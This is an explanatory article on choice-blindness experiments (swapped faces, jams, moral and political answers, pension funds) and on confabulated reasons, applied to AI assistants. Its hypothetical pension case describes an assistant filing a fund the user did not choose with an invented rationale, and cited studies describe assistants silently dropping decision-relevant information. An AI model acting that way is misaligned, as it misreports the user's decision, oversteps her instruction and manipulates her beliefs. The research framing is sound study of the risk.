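# Choice blindness and AI-supplied reasons for decisions people did not make

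## What choice blindness is, and how an AI assistant could produce it

Choice blindness is a finding from experimental psychology that people given something they did not choose often accept it as their own choice and, when asked, give reasons for having chosen it. A group based at Lund University in Sweden named the effect in 2005 in a study that used photographs of faces, and researchers have since looked for it in decisions about jam, politics and pensions. The effect is relevant to AI because assistants built on language models now recommend options, fill in forms for users and write up what users decided and why. At any of these steps, the assistant can return a wrong decision or an invented reason that looks like the user's own.

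### The face experiment

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, told 120 participants that they were studying choice and facial attractiveness. The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. He then laid the photographs face down and slid what appeared to be the chosen one across the table. On some trials, he had hidden a card showing the opposite face behind each photograph. On those trials, he slid over the hidden card with the rejected face, while his sleeve covered the card left behind. The participant saw neither face for about two seconds, then picked up the card and immediately had to say why they had chosen it.

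Each participant saw 15 pairs of faces, with swaps at the seventh, tenth and fourteenth. The experimenter also asked for reasons on three trials without a swap, so that the researchers could compare explanations of real choices with explanations of swapped ones. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. The researchers used two sets of pairs, which averaged 5.7 and 3.4 on a ten-point scale of similarity.

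The researchers excluded two participants who noticed the trick because it was performed clumsily, which left 354 swaps. Participants reported 46 of these, or 13%, while the card was in front of them (concurrent detection). Including swaps they reported or identified only in the interview afterwards (retrospective detection), they detected at most 26%. People who set their own pace did better than people given a fixed two or five seconds, but even they noticed no more than 27% of swaps concurrently when the faces were dissimilar. Across the whole experiment, the similarity of the faces made no difference to detection, which counts against the explanation that participants simply mixed up two similar pictures.

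These figures are based on what people said in a setting that gave them no reason to suspect a swap. The researchers had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been asked to look for them. Pupil measurements in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) also suggest that many people notice a swap but don't mention it.

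Some participants gave reasons for choices they had not made. Live Science's *Duped and Clueless* quotes a man who called a face he had rejected "radiant", said he would sooner have approached her in a bar than the other woman, and added, "I like earrings!" Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), points out that if only the swapped-in face has such a detail, the detail cannot have been the reason for the original choice. Other participants praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so their explanations partly reflected their original choice. A remark such as "she has a nice face" fits either picture and doesn't show which choice the participant was explaining.

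Raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference between those and the rest. Participants also did not run out of things to say more often after a swap. The only difference was small. Participants questioned their own motives aloud more often after swaps, but in only 5% of those explanations.

Toward the end of the interview, the experimenter asked participants who had voiced no suspicion whether they would notice if they were in a study where someone secretly switched the faces they chose. Of the participants who had missed every swap, 84% said they would. So a person's confidence that they would notice a wrong outcome is poor evidence that they would notice it.

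### Choice blindness and confabulation

Choice blindness is accepting an outcome as one's own choice when one did not choose it, without reporting the mismatch. A swap is the hidden replacement of a person's chosen option or recorded answer with a different one. Confabulation is unintentionally giving a false account of why one made a choice. Lars Hall used that word when he spoke to Live Science about the explanations participants gave in 2005. He thought the participants were sincere and had put their reasons together after the fact.

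Two examples from the philosophical literature on self-knowledge show the difference between confabulation and choice blindness. In the first, Anna picks chocolate ice cream because her sister did, but when asked why, she says chocolate is her favourite flavour. She knows what she chose and is mistaken only about why, so she has confabulated without being choice-blind. In the second, Anna asks for chocolate, but her mother mishears, congratulates her on choosing vanilla and asks why she did. Anna replies that vanilla is the more delicate flavour, giving a reason for a choice she did not make. This is choice blindness only if she means what she says and is not just playing along to avoid contradicting her mother. Philosophers disagree about whether Anna has misidentified her choice or has changed her mind without noticing, and the definition above leaves that open.

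Evidence that people confabulate about choices they really made is older than the face experiment. Johansson's thesis discusses a 1977 study in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to judge them. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position. They talked about the fabric's quality instead. The shoppers were explaining choices they had actually made, since nobody had swapped the stockings.

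### Where an assistant comes in

Suppose an employee chooses a workplace pension fund through an AI assistant. She picks fund A, but the assistant files fund B with the note "you preferred the lower fees". Some days later, a colleague asks about her pension, and she says she chose B because it was cheaper.

McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, tested a similar situation without an AI. They asked 100 people to build hypothetical pension portfolios, each of three to six funds, from materials modelled on those of real Irish providers. An experimenter typed each portfolio into a computer, and it appeared on the participant's screen about five seconds later. In two of the five rounds, the experimenter replaced one fund before the portfolio appeared. Participants caught between 28.5% and 37.2% of the swaps, depending on whether people who caught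 the first swap, and so left the experiment, are assumed to have caught the second. One participant who had picked a cautious bond fund explained the replacement by saying they liked the idea of investing in the Asia-Pacific region.

That participant was in the minority. Only 20% of the explanations for undetected swaps contained details that contradicted the original choice. In 62%, people described the fund they had first picked, even though the screen showed a different one. They had not objected to the replacement, but it is hard to say that they had come to believe in it. The money was also imaginary, and people may read a real pension confirmation either more carefully or less carefully.

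The note about fees could come from the assistant's memory, since many assistants store facts about a user from earlier conversations. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how such memories distort answers, describes assistants treating a stored preference as the user's default goal instead of as one piece of context among several. If the employee once complained about bank charges, a saved line about low fees could bias the filing toward fund B and also supply the justification. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) examines the filing step itself. In its simulations, an executive discusses a consequential decision with a model and later gives an instruction that departs from that history. The researchers then check whether the model delivers the requested document, and whether any intervention comes before the document or inside it. The employee's case involves an intervention inside the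 document, where she may never read far enough to see it.

Her example combines a changed decision with an AI-supplied rationale, which is a reason for a person's decision that the person did not have until an AI system wrote or suggested it. Either can occur without the other. An assistant can also influence the employee before they have decided anything.

| Case | What happens to the choice | Where the reason comes from | Pension version |
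|---|---|---|---|
| Swap with a self-made reason | Someone or something replaces it | The person | She picks A, the assistant files B without comment, and she explains B in her own words |
| Swap with an AI-supplied rationale | The assistant replaces it | The assistant | She picks A, the assistant files B with the note about fees, and she repeats the note |
| Real choice with an AI-supplied rationale | It stands | The assistant | She picks A because a colleague did, the assistant files A with a note about fees, and she cites the fees |
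| Steered choice with a reason that feels self-made | The assistant influences it beforehand | The person, as far as she can tell | The assistant leaves out B's drawbacks, she picks B, and she credits her own comparison |

The classic experiments tested only swaps for which participants came up with their own reasons. The Lund group's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) reports the same effect when an animated character on a screen presented and swapped the options, so a human experimenter does not seem to be essential. The options can also be AI-written text. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people choose the better of two chatbot answers and then sometimes showed them the rejected one under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." One participant praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet. As with the remark about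 earrings, the participant came up with this reason without help.

The detection rates may not apply to swaps that come with a rationale. A ready-made reason might make fund B easier to accept, because the employee no longer has to find something to like about it herself. It might also help her notice the swap. If she never thought about fees, a note citing them gives her a second mismatch to notice, and its plain wording may mean more to her than a fund's name. Her opinion of the assistant probably matters too. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that participants reported mismatches more often when the experimenter seemed less reliable, which suggests that people would scrutinize an assistant with a good record less.

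When the assistant records the right fund but the wrong reason for choosing it, there is no swapped outcome to notice, so we can infer little from the face experiment about how often people would object. This could easily happen with systems designed to supply reasons. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that AI systems help consumers reconstruct their past decisions, including timestamps, prices and rationales. A receipt can confirm the time and price, but consumers can usually check the rationale only against their own memory, which the system is meant to support.

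Steering is even harder to notice. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) keeps the question and the saved facts about the user the same, changes one stored belief (for instance, by adding that the user "prefers short, simple answers"), and compares the assistant's answers. It mainly finds that stored preferences lead assistants to drop, without saying so, information that would change the decision or protect the user. It also counts answers that pick an option for the user without explaining the trade-off. At most 3% of answers did this when the stored memory was neutral. A user who takes such an option has made a real choice, as the stocking shoppers did, but she cannot list the missing fact among her influences because she never saw it.

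### When a reason counts as the person's own

If the employee says "yes, the fees" when the confirmation appears, her answer is weak evidence that she sincerely endorses that reason. She may be skimming, or she may trust the form over her own memory. To endorse the reason sincerely, she must hold it as her own and show this by relying on it later, not only by agreeing when asked. Four tests are relevant to whether she does.

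She should **repeat the reason later, unprompted**, with the note out of sight and nobody suggesting fees to her. Johansson's thesis describes a computer version of the face experiment that ended with a surprise memory test, in which participants tended to remember the swapped-in picture as the one they had originally preferred. This partly meets the criterion, but the experimenters had raised the subject, and they tested memory of the choice, not the reason.

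The reason should also **guide further choices**. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) let people choose a second time from the same pairs of faces. Participants picked their original face again in 93.3% of ordinary trials but in only 43.8% of trials with an undetected swap. The swap plainly affected their later choices, but the reason they stated, such as the earrings, may not have, since liking the swapped face more would produce the same result. For the pension, a better test would be a new decision, such as one between two savings accounts, where a concern for fees would favor one account and the employee's earlier habits would favor the other.

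A further test is whether she **holds the reason with normal confidence**, as firmly as she holds her reasons for decisions that nobody tampered with. The explanations in the 2005 experiment meet this test. Participants' certainty was middling, at around 3.3 on a five-point scale, but it was no lower after a swap. This is the easiest test to satisfy on its own, because people can speak fluently and confidently about something they will forget by the evening.

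The hardest requirement is that the employee still hold the reason after learning where it came from. She could be shown the log, with her instruction to file A and the assistant's note about fees. If she drops the reason at once, she had been holding it on the assistant's authority. If she thinks it over and decides that low fees do matter to her, the reason has become hers, but it is still false as an account of what she did on the day, when she chose A. The closest evidence from the face experiments is that participants who detected a swap went back to their original pick 82.5% of the time. But they had noticed the wrong face, not learned that someone else had written their reason, and they may have had firmer preferences to begin with.

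## How often swaps are accepted, and whether people notice them

In their 2013 paper on a pension experiment, McLaughlin and Somerville reported that earlier studies had consistently found that only 20–35% of participants detected a swap. The range is now much wider, with people objecting to between one in seven and three in five swaps, depending on the experiment. There is also good evidence that some people who said nothing had noticed the swap.

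### Detection rates from jam to religion

In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) posed as consultants checking the quality of a Swedish supermarket's jam and tea. They asked 180 shoppers to taste two jams and smell two teas, and to say which of each pair they preferred. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider inside, with a different variety in each half. On swapped trials, an experimenter turned each jar over while putting it back on the table, so when the shopper went back to the preferred jar to explain the choice, the top half held the other variety. Each shopper got one swap, of either jam or tea.

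Shoppers objected on the spot to 14.4% of the jam swaps and 13.8% of the tea swaps. Detection came to about a third for both when it also included shoppers who said at the end that they had noticed, and those who found the sample stronger or sweeter the second time without realizing it was a different product. Even for very different pairs, such as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or a mango tea and one that smelled of the aniseed spirit Pernod, shoppers objected immediately to no more than a fifth of the swaps. On a ten-point scale of how easy the products were to tell apart, ratings averaged 7.3 for jam and 8.0 for tea, and people who had missed a swap gave much the same ratings as people who had not had one.

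Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, extended the method from tastes to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a clipboard with 12 moral statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles and half rated current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath. For example, "forbidden" became "permitted", but the person's rating stayed the same. The experimenter then asked them to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now meant the opposite.

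Participants corrected 41.3% of the reversals immediately and 47.2% in total, and 69% of participants missed at least one. The researchers had excluded answers at the neutral midpoint, so each reversal contradicted an opinion the participant had given. The missed reversals shifted answers by an average of 4.4 points on the scale. Even when participants had chosen either end of the scale, they missed 31.4% of the reversals. According to Scientific American, 53% of participants argued unequivocally against their original view on at least one statement.

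An obvious explanation is that people forget what they said. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, tested this with 88 participants, who rated how sympathetic they found 20 women's faces on a ten-point scale. A computer then showed them each face again with its rating and asked for reasons for ten of the ratings. It had moved three of those ten by three points. Participants objected to 107 of the 264 altered ratings, or 40.5%. (The paper's abstract gives about 41% as the share they missed, which is a slip.)

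After a few personality questionnaires, the researchers revealed that they had changed some ratings and asked participants to recall the originals. Participants recalled the exact number for 46.2% of the altered ratings and 45.8% of the unaltered ones. They gave the false number only 2.7% of the time. Participants who had let an altered rating pass still recalled the true one exactly in 42.7% of cases, compared with 52.3% for those who had objected, a difference that was not statistically significant. The alterations did affect recall, since recalled ratings drifted about half a point from the original in the direction of the change, compared with a quarter of a point for unaltered ratings. Participants may also have rated the faces afresh and arrived at the same number. Still, if people can produce the true answer a few minutes after accepting a false one, forgetting can't fully explain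 why they accepted it.

The correction rate was higher for political opinions. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Strandberg, Hall and colleagues, 2019), 118 people marked their agreement with 12 political statements on a tablet, which then moved three of the marks to the opposite side of the scale. Participants corrected 58.4% of the moved marks. Individuals differed widely, with 15 accepting all of the false answers they saw and 27 correcting all of theirs.

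In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) extended the method to religion in three studies. They reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good. A "substantial portion" of participants endorsed and justified the reversed answers. Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to catch the change. Attitudes measured afterward had moved toward the false answers, with an effect of more than one standard deviation, which is large for a psychology experiment.

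| Domain | Source | Design and sample | Reported at the time | Detected in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | 120 people, three swapped photographs each | 13% | At most 26% |
| Jam | Hall and colleagues | 180 shoppers, one swap each, of jam or tea | 14.4% | 33.3%, including changes in taste |
| Tea | Hall and colleagues | The same shoppers | 13.8% | 32.2%, including changes in smell |
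| Moral statements | Hall and colleagues | 160 people in a park, two reversed statements each | 41.3% | 47.2% |
| Ratings of faces | Sagana and colleagues | 88 people, mostly students, three altered ratings each | 40.5% | – |
| Political statements | Strandberg and colleagues | 118 people, three moved answers each | 58.4% | – |
| Religious attitudes | McKay and colleagues | Three studies with reversed answers | "A substantial portion" of participants accepted reversals | – |

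### Why the rates differ

Detection rates vary partly because the options differ. Shoppers caught more swaps between the least similar jams than between the most similar ones, and the same was true of tea, but similarity made no difference to detection in the 2005 face experiment. Familiar options also make swaps easier to notice. Grassi and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Somerville and McGowan in which children choosing between well-known chocolate brands caught about 85% of swaps.

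How firmly someone holds the particular answer also matters. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people reported more swaps when they had been confident in their choice. Strandberg and colleagues tested similar predictors in politics and found only one that worked, the distance of the original answer from the middle of the scale. After they accounted for that, people's ratings of the issue's importance, their own certainty and their interest in politics added little. Neither of two questionnaire scores, for how much participants enjoyed thinking hard and how much they cared about being consistent, predicted who would correct a false answer. In the park, people who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing swaps than anyone else.

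People report swaps more often after the first one, so the number of swaps matters when comparing studies. Participants in the 2014 rating study objected to 35.2% of the first alterations and 46.6% of the third. The rise was steeper in a photograph experiment by Grassi and colleagues, which used eight swaps per person. Ten of 41 people (24%) reported the first swap, within the old 20–35% range, but participants reported 56.4% of all eight. In studies with a single swap, such as the supermarket one, people have no earlier swap to make them suspicious.

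Studies also differ in what they count as detection. In the supermarket study, more than a third of the detections came from shoppers who noticed a change in taste or smell but never suspected that they had the wrong product. Grassi and colleagues counted any clear reference to the original choice as detection. By that rule, some of the pension savers who went on describing their original fund might have counted as detecting the swap. Rates also depend on whether they count swaps or people. In the park study, participants caught nearly half of the reversals, but more than two-thirds of the participants accepted at least one.

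### The objection that people notice and say nothing

A summary of the research by Johansson and his Lund colleagues calls choice blindness "a robust, replicable, and often dramatic effect". Grassi and colleagues in Tübingen agree that people often fail to object to a swap, but doubt that they fail to notice it. In most choice-blindness experiments, nobody tells participants that they may object, and objecting means interrupting the task and perhaps accusing the experimenter of a mistake or a trick. A participant who notices the swap but politely explains the wrong picture looks the same as one who never noticed. If this covert detection is common, the usual detection rates are too low.

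Researchers showed 41 people 30 pairs of color photographs and asked which one in each pair had scored higher in a photography competition. On 16 of the trials, a photograph then appeared alone for five seconds, and the participant had to explain aloud why they had picked it. On eight of these trials, the photograph was the one they had not picked. A computer made the swaps, so no sleight of hand helped make them convincing. An eye tracker measured the participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised.

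Participants reported 185 of the 328 swaps (56.4%) as they happened. After the experiment, the researchers explained what they had done, gave participants a sheet showing all 30 pairs in a new order, and asked them to mark the ones they thought had been swapped. Participants correctly marked 277 of the 328 swaps, including 115 (83%) of those they had not reported. (The paper gives the total of unreported swaps as 135 in one place and 138 in another, and the percentage fits 138.) Guessing can't explain this, since participants wrongly marked fewer than one unswapped pair each, on average. The ten participants who had reported no swaps correctly marked an average of 6.7 of their eight, about as many as everyone else.

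Pupil measurements fit this account. Participants' pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, whether or not the participant reported the swap, and the researchers found no pupil difference between reported and unreported swaps. Using pupil size alone, they could tell swapped trials from ordinary ones 65.5% of the time but could not tell which swaps the participant would report.

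The researchers also asked people why they had said nothing. Of 13 participants who had reported some swaps and explained their silence about others, 11 had thought they pressed the wrong key, and seven had thought something was wrong with the experiment. They could choose more than one answer. Nine of the ten who never reported a swap had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. One of these ten was visibly surprised by the first two swaps, said they had not chosen that picture, and then gave reasons for choosing it. Other people waited until they were certain before speaking up. At the sixth swap, one told the experimenter that they had sometimes wondered whether they were mistaken, "but this time I'm very sure". Some people also seemed indifferent. They described some pairs as so similar that either picture would do, and later marked those same pairs as swapped.

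The second experiment showed 23 participants black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as in much of the earlier research. They reported about as many swaps as before (110 of 184, or 59.8%), but the results on the sheet were very different. Participants marked only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported, or 29%. For the other 48, about a quarter of all swaps, they neither said anything at the time nor identified the pair afterward. Their pupils widened on these 48 trials as well.

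### How well the objection holds up

There is evidence for covert detection besides the sheet. Before revealing the swaps, the researchers asked the people in the photograph experiment whether they had noticed anything special, and 30 of the 41 said that their selections had changed. Several had already said so during the task. So it is very likely that many of these people noticed swaps and did not mention some of them at the time. It is less clear how many swaps they noticed without saying so, and whether people in other experiments do the same.

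The conditions made the swaps unusually easy to notice. Participants looked at the wrong photograph for five seconds before speaking, whereas people in the 2005 experiment had to start explaining as soon as they picked up the card. The eight swaps also gave participants time to work out what was happening. Grassi and colleagues write that up to 80% of participants withheld reports. This is the share of people who let at least one of the eight swaps pass without comment, not the share of swaps that people silently noticed.

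Participants may also have marked swaps on the sheet that they had not noticed earlier, because by then they knew that the researchers had swapped some pictures and could look for them. For example, someone might remember preferring the beach to the forest and also remember explaining the forest, but connect the two memories only on seeing both pictures on the sheet. In the 2014 rating study, people who had raised no objection could often still recall their original answer, so the memories needed for this can be present. The study can't show how often this happens, since some of those people may have noticed the swap and said nothing.

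The sheet also misses many face swaps that people noticed. Participants marked only 53% of the face swaps they had objected to out loud, and they wrongly marked 9% of the unswapped pairs. A rough correction assumes that silently noticed swaps are as easy to remember as reported ones, and that people mark swaps they missed no more often than unswapped pairs. On those assumptions, participants had noticed a little under half of the unreported face swaps and about 96% of the unreported swaps of color photographs. Both figures are too high if people worked out some of the swaps only when they saw the sheet. Still, they suggest that the photograph result does not carry over to faces, which much of the earlier research used.

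The pupil data do not establish that wide pupils mean conscious noticing. That would require a comparison with pupils on swaps that people really missed, and the photograph experiment had almost none of these. Only 16 such trials, from 11 people, had usable pupil recordings. The widening on them was not statistically significant, either because there was none or because there were too few trials to detect it. The face experiment had more missed swaps, and pupils widened on those too. People may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten which faces were involved, or their eyes and brain may have registered that something was off without their becoming aware of it.

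In *Looking at choice blindness* (2023), Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues also found wider pupils on unreported swaps, but they attributed this to mental effort and concluded that participants were unaware of the change. Grassi and colleagues reply that their own participants could identify the swapped trials afterward, which the earlier study had not tested. That is a good answer for the photographs, but not for the 48 face swaps that nobody identified. Grassi and colleagues write in their abstract that the results suggest "no failure of detection", which is a stronger claim than those 48 trials support.

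If people keep quiet mainly because speaking up is awkward, an easy way to object should reveal most of the swaps they noticed but did not report. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) gave 80 people a button reading "I actually prefer the other face" next to the possible reasons for their choice. Participants still accepted 77% of ordinary swaps. Someone who believed they had clicked on the wrong face by accident could have used the button without accusing anyone. It would be less likely to prompt an objection from someone who thought the wrong faces were part of the experiment, as nearly all of the consistently silent people in Tübingen did.

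The results of another condition in the same experiment are harder to explain as reluctance to object. Participants chose by moving the mouse to where their preferred face had been. On some trials, the computer pushed the cursor to the opposite side but then displayed the face they had wanted. They rejected it 59% of the time, and were very confident that they preferred the other one. In those cases they were willing to object, but failed to recognize what they had chosen. They seem to have relied on where the cursor went, because anyone who had kept track of the face would have accepted it. Participants had seen each pair of faces for only three seconds, so the result may apply more to unfamiliar faces than to funds or opinions.

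Long before 2025, the Lund group had responded to the objection that people notice swaps but don't say so. Hall and colleagues argued that shoppers expect a second spoonful to taste a little different and have no reason to hide that they noticed a difference. They also pointed out that they had asked about detection after revealing the trick, when people would be more tempted to claim they had noticed than to deny it. Many shoppers were astonished to learn of the swap. People who had missed a swap were also just as confident in their choice as people who had not had one, though someone hiding a doubt might be expected to give a lower rating.

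One of their results fits poorly with this defense. The researchers had promised half of the shoppers their chosen product as a gift, expecting this to make them pay more attention. For tea, shoppers promised a gift detected 19.6% of swaps, while the others detected 46.3%. Hall and colleagues thought the shoppers without a gift had probably overstated how often they noticed, but they acknowledged that people might be less willing to complain to someone who is giving them a present. There was no such difference for jam, so both explanations remain uncertain.

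Even when people object to a swapped answer, very few suspect that somebody altered it. In the park, they said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Strandberg and colleagues sorted the explanations people gave when correcting answers and found that 36.8% were about the participant's own mistake, 33.9% about a fault in the equipment and 29.2% about a change of mind. The silent participants in Tübingen had come up with much the same explanations. Some people who think they pressed the wrong key correct the answer and others let it go, and small features of the situation may decide which they do.

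People often notice swaps without reporting them, at least in computer tasks with memorable pictures and plenty of time. This probably explains many of the unreported swaps in experiments with faces, but it has not been shown to explain all of them. There is no comparable measurement for swaps done by sleight of hand. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully apply to those swaps, because a good magic trick can persuade people that their own memory is at fault.

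### When people have a reason to doubt the outcome

Marchant and colleagues varied what participants believed about the experimenters but kept the swaps the same. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer, with swaps in three of the 15 trials. They picked their reasons from a row of buttons, including one that read "I chose the other card". After the eighth trial, some of them saw a fake Windows error message, and an actor playing either a competent or an incompetent researcher came in to fix it.

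Before the error message, each group reported 11% to 15% of swaps. On the first swap after it, 44% of the students who had met the bungling researcher reported the change, compared with 11% of those who had met the capable one and 13% of a group that saw no error. By the last swap, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

In a second experiment, the cue was given outside the task. The actor, pretending to be another participant, chatted with 41 students in the waiting room and either praised or criticized the laboratory. Of the students who heard criticism, 25% reported the first swap, compared with none of those who heard praise. By the third swap, the reporting rate was about 15% in both groups. In an online version with 442 people, a welcome message that made the research team sound inexperienced also raised reporting of the first swap, and the effect again faded.

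Doubting the experimenter may make people better at noticing swaps, or readier to mention the ones they already notice. False alarms help to separate these explanations, because better noticing would not produce them. In the waiting-room and online experiments, people who expected incompetence were also more likely to say an outcome was wrong when it was right, although the rates were low (2.9% against 0.4% with the waiting-room chat, and 3.9% against 2.4% online). Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap triggers a noisy error signal, and that people report the swap only when the signal passes a threshold. If they trust the experimenter, the threshold is high and they attribute a weak signal to their own confusion. If they expect mistakes, a weaker signal is enough. The researchers can't rule out that people also find it easier to correct an experimenter who seems incompetent.

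On this account, people can notice a swap to different degrees. Some who don't report a swap may have a slight sense that something is off without ever thinking "this is not what I chose". It would be too strong to say that they missed the swap entirely, or that they knew about it and kept quiet. Even on the trial where doubt helped most, more than half of the students accepted the wrong face.

Helping people remember their choice can raise detection more than a hint of incompetence does. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) used an elicitation interview, in which an interviewer guides the person back through the moment of choosing. Marchant and colleagues report that participants in this study detected 80% of swaps with the interview and 33% without it. The interview may have brought back details that participants would not otherwise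 have recalled, or it may have led them to take their memory more seriously when it conflicted with the picture in front of them. Either way, many people who would have accepted the swap still had the memories they needed to reject it. This agrees with the 2014 finding that people could recall ratings they had just allowed someone to change.

### Missing a swap and keeping quiet about one

In the pension example, the employee's confirmation shows fund B instead of fund A. If she doesn't notice the change, she believes she chose B, so any reason she gives for it is sincere and she can go on to endorse it.

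If she notices the change but keeps quiet, she still knows that she chose A. She may think she clicked on the wrong line, or assume that the assistant had some reason for the change. She can still give a good explanation for B if asked. Eight of the ten people in Tübingen who never reported a swap said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen while knowing it was the wrong one. An explanation like this is a way of getting on with the task, so there is no reason to expect her to stand by it after the conversation.

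She could also notice the change but persuade herself that she picked B after all, because the form looks official and she was in a hurry. From then on, she would believe the record as firmly as someone who never noticed the change. Or she could decide that B is fine and knowingly accept it, which would be a new choice, not choice blindness. A transcript of what she said would not reliably distinguish these cases. That would require asking her what she remembers, preferably before anyone tells her about the swap.

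Her views may also change if she keeps quiet. In research for the Bial Foundation, people who explained answers they knew were not their own shifted their attitudes about as much as people whom the researchers had deceived. So the employee might come to see fund B more favorably just by arguing for it, even though she remembers picking A.

Her pension provider cannot tell whether she missed the change or decided not to mention it. Its file shows fund B, a stated preference for lower fees and no objection, and her contributions go into B either way.

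## How people build reasons for a swapped choice, and how the reasons change their views

The employee whose confirmation shows fund B can explain why she chose it, even though she picked fund A. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed a theory of where such explanations come from almost thirty years before the face experiment. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, they argued that people have "little or no direct introspective access to higher order cognitive processes", meaning the processes behind their judgments and choices. On this view, people who explain a choice mostly work out what would plausibly lead someone to choose that option and report it as their own reason, without consulting a memory of making the choice.

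In the stockings study, shoppers credited the fabric when position had swayed them. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. In another experiment, two groups watched the same film, one of them with loud construction work outside the room. The people who heard the noise said it had spoiled their enjoyment, but they rated the film as highly as the other group did. Relying on common sense would lead to both mistakes, since fabric, unlike position, is a sensible reason for choosing stockings, and noise is a sensible reason for enjoying a film less.

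The shoppers in the stockings study may still have had some insight into their choices. If a shopper handled the last pair and found it the softest, "it felt softer" is a correct report of her experience, even though she doesn't know that the order of the pairs affected how they felt. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the case, argues that sceptical readings of it are wrong about what introspection should be expected to reveal. People's insight into their choices also varies from task to task. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) cites a study of 13 stockbrokers in which the importance they said they gave to different factors correlated only weakly (0.34) with the importance implied by their picks, but notes that people doing similar tasks are sometimes very accurate.

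### Building an answer from the option in hand

The man who said "I like earrings!" in the face experiment could have given that answer without remembering his original choice. The question "why did you choose her?" implied that he had chosen her, and the card in his hand seemed to confirm it. He could then have looked for something attractive in the picture, noticed the earrings, drawn on what he knew about his own tastes or people's tastes in general, and presented the earrings as the reason he had when he chose. An onlooker with the same card could have done most of this too.

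People can also build reasons for survey answers that have been reversed. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) includes two transcripts from the tablet study of political opinions. One woman had marked 93% agreement with bringing back a tax on the rich, but the tablet showed her 15%. She explained that people who earn more have often studied hard and invested a lot, so "you should rather get rewarded". A man had marked 85% agreement with legalizing downloads of copyrighted material for personal use, but the tablet showed him 10%. He admitted that he downloaded things all the time, which made his answer seem strange, but then he thought of people in the entertainment industry who lose income. He ended by saying, "I feel very split".

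The woman's argument contains no trace of her original view, but the man's does, because he remembered a fact about his own behavior that didn't fit the answer on the screen and had to explain it away. Most people probably have some memory to draw on, as the pension savers did when they kept describing the fund they had first picked. But they can still rely on the record in front of them to decide which side they are supposed to be on.

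### How explanations of swapped and real choices compare

Raters in the 2005 experiment found no difference between explanations of swapped and real choices. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) compared the reports again. According to Strandberg, neither its qualitative analysis nor its quantitative analysis of the language distinguished the two kinds of explanation. For the moral survey in the park, independent raters read people's arguments and estimated what answer each person had given. They also could not tell arguments for reversed answers from arguments for real ones.

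The Lund group has suggested that people may construct explanations of their real choices the same way they explain swapped ones. The similarity of the explanations only weakly supports this, because someone might remember why they chose one face and improvise an equally good reason for another, and the raters' scales may have been too coarse to detect the difference.

Brain imaging did find a difference. Vogel had 57 people choose between faces in a scanner and then silently explain their choices. When they explained a swapped face without having reported the swap, areas linked to understanding other people, checking memories and deliberate control were more active than when they explained a real choice. No area was more active for the real choices. Vogel interprets this to mean that people use the same process to explain themselves as to explain others, and that it takes more work after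 a swap. But the extra activity could also have come from people half noticing the swap, or noticing it and not reporting it. Because they explained their choices silently, nobody knows what reasons they gave.

### Why giving reasons might change a view

According to self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s, people learn their own attitudes partly as an observer would, by looking at what they have done. Someone who sees her mark at 15% infers that she must oppose the tax. The weaker her own sense of the issue, the more she relies on the mark. If the theory is right, people's views should shift whenever they believe the false answer is theirs, even if they never argue for it and feel no discomfort. Giving reasons would add to the effect, because they would also observe themselves defending the answer. But people who know the answer isn't theirs should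 infer little from it.

According to cognitive dissonance theory, people who favor a tax but see themselves on record against it feel discomfort, and they change their view to get rid of the feeling. The theory predicts signs of distress, and Strandberg rejects it as an explanation of choice blindness because hundreds of interviews with participants revealed none. This evidence is fairly weak, since mild discomfort is easy to miss and the interviews were not designed to measure it. A bigger problem for the theory is that participants in the tablet studies could have ended any discomfort by pressing a button to change the answer.

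People asked to explain a choice may also look for reasons that others will accept, whether or not those reasons led to the choice. Strandberg discusses a related idea from the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki, that people interpret themselves mainly to prepare for future dealings with others. If the arguments themselves change people's views, people should shift more when they argue for an answer than when they merely confirm it, and they should shift even when they know the position isn't theirs. In a 1954 experiment, Irving Janis and Bert King had people argue aloud for forecasts, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. Those who argued moved toward the forecasts more than those who did not. The Bial Foundation research on people who knowingly defended false answers also supports this idea.

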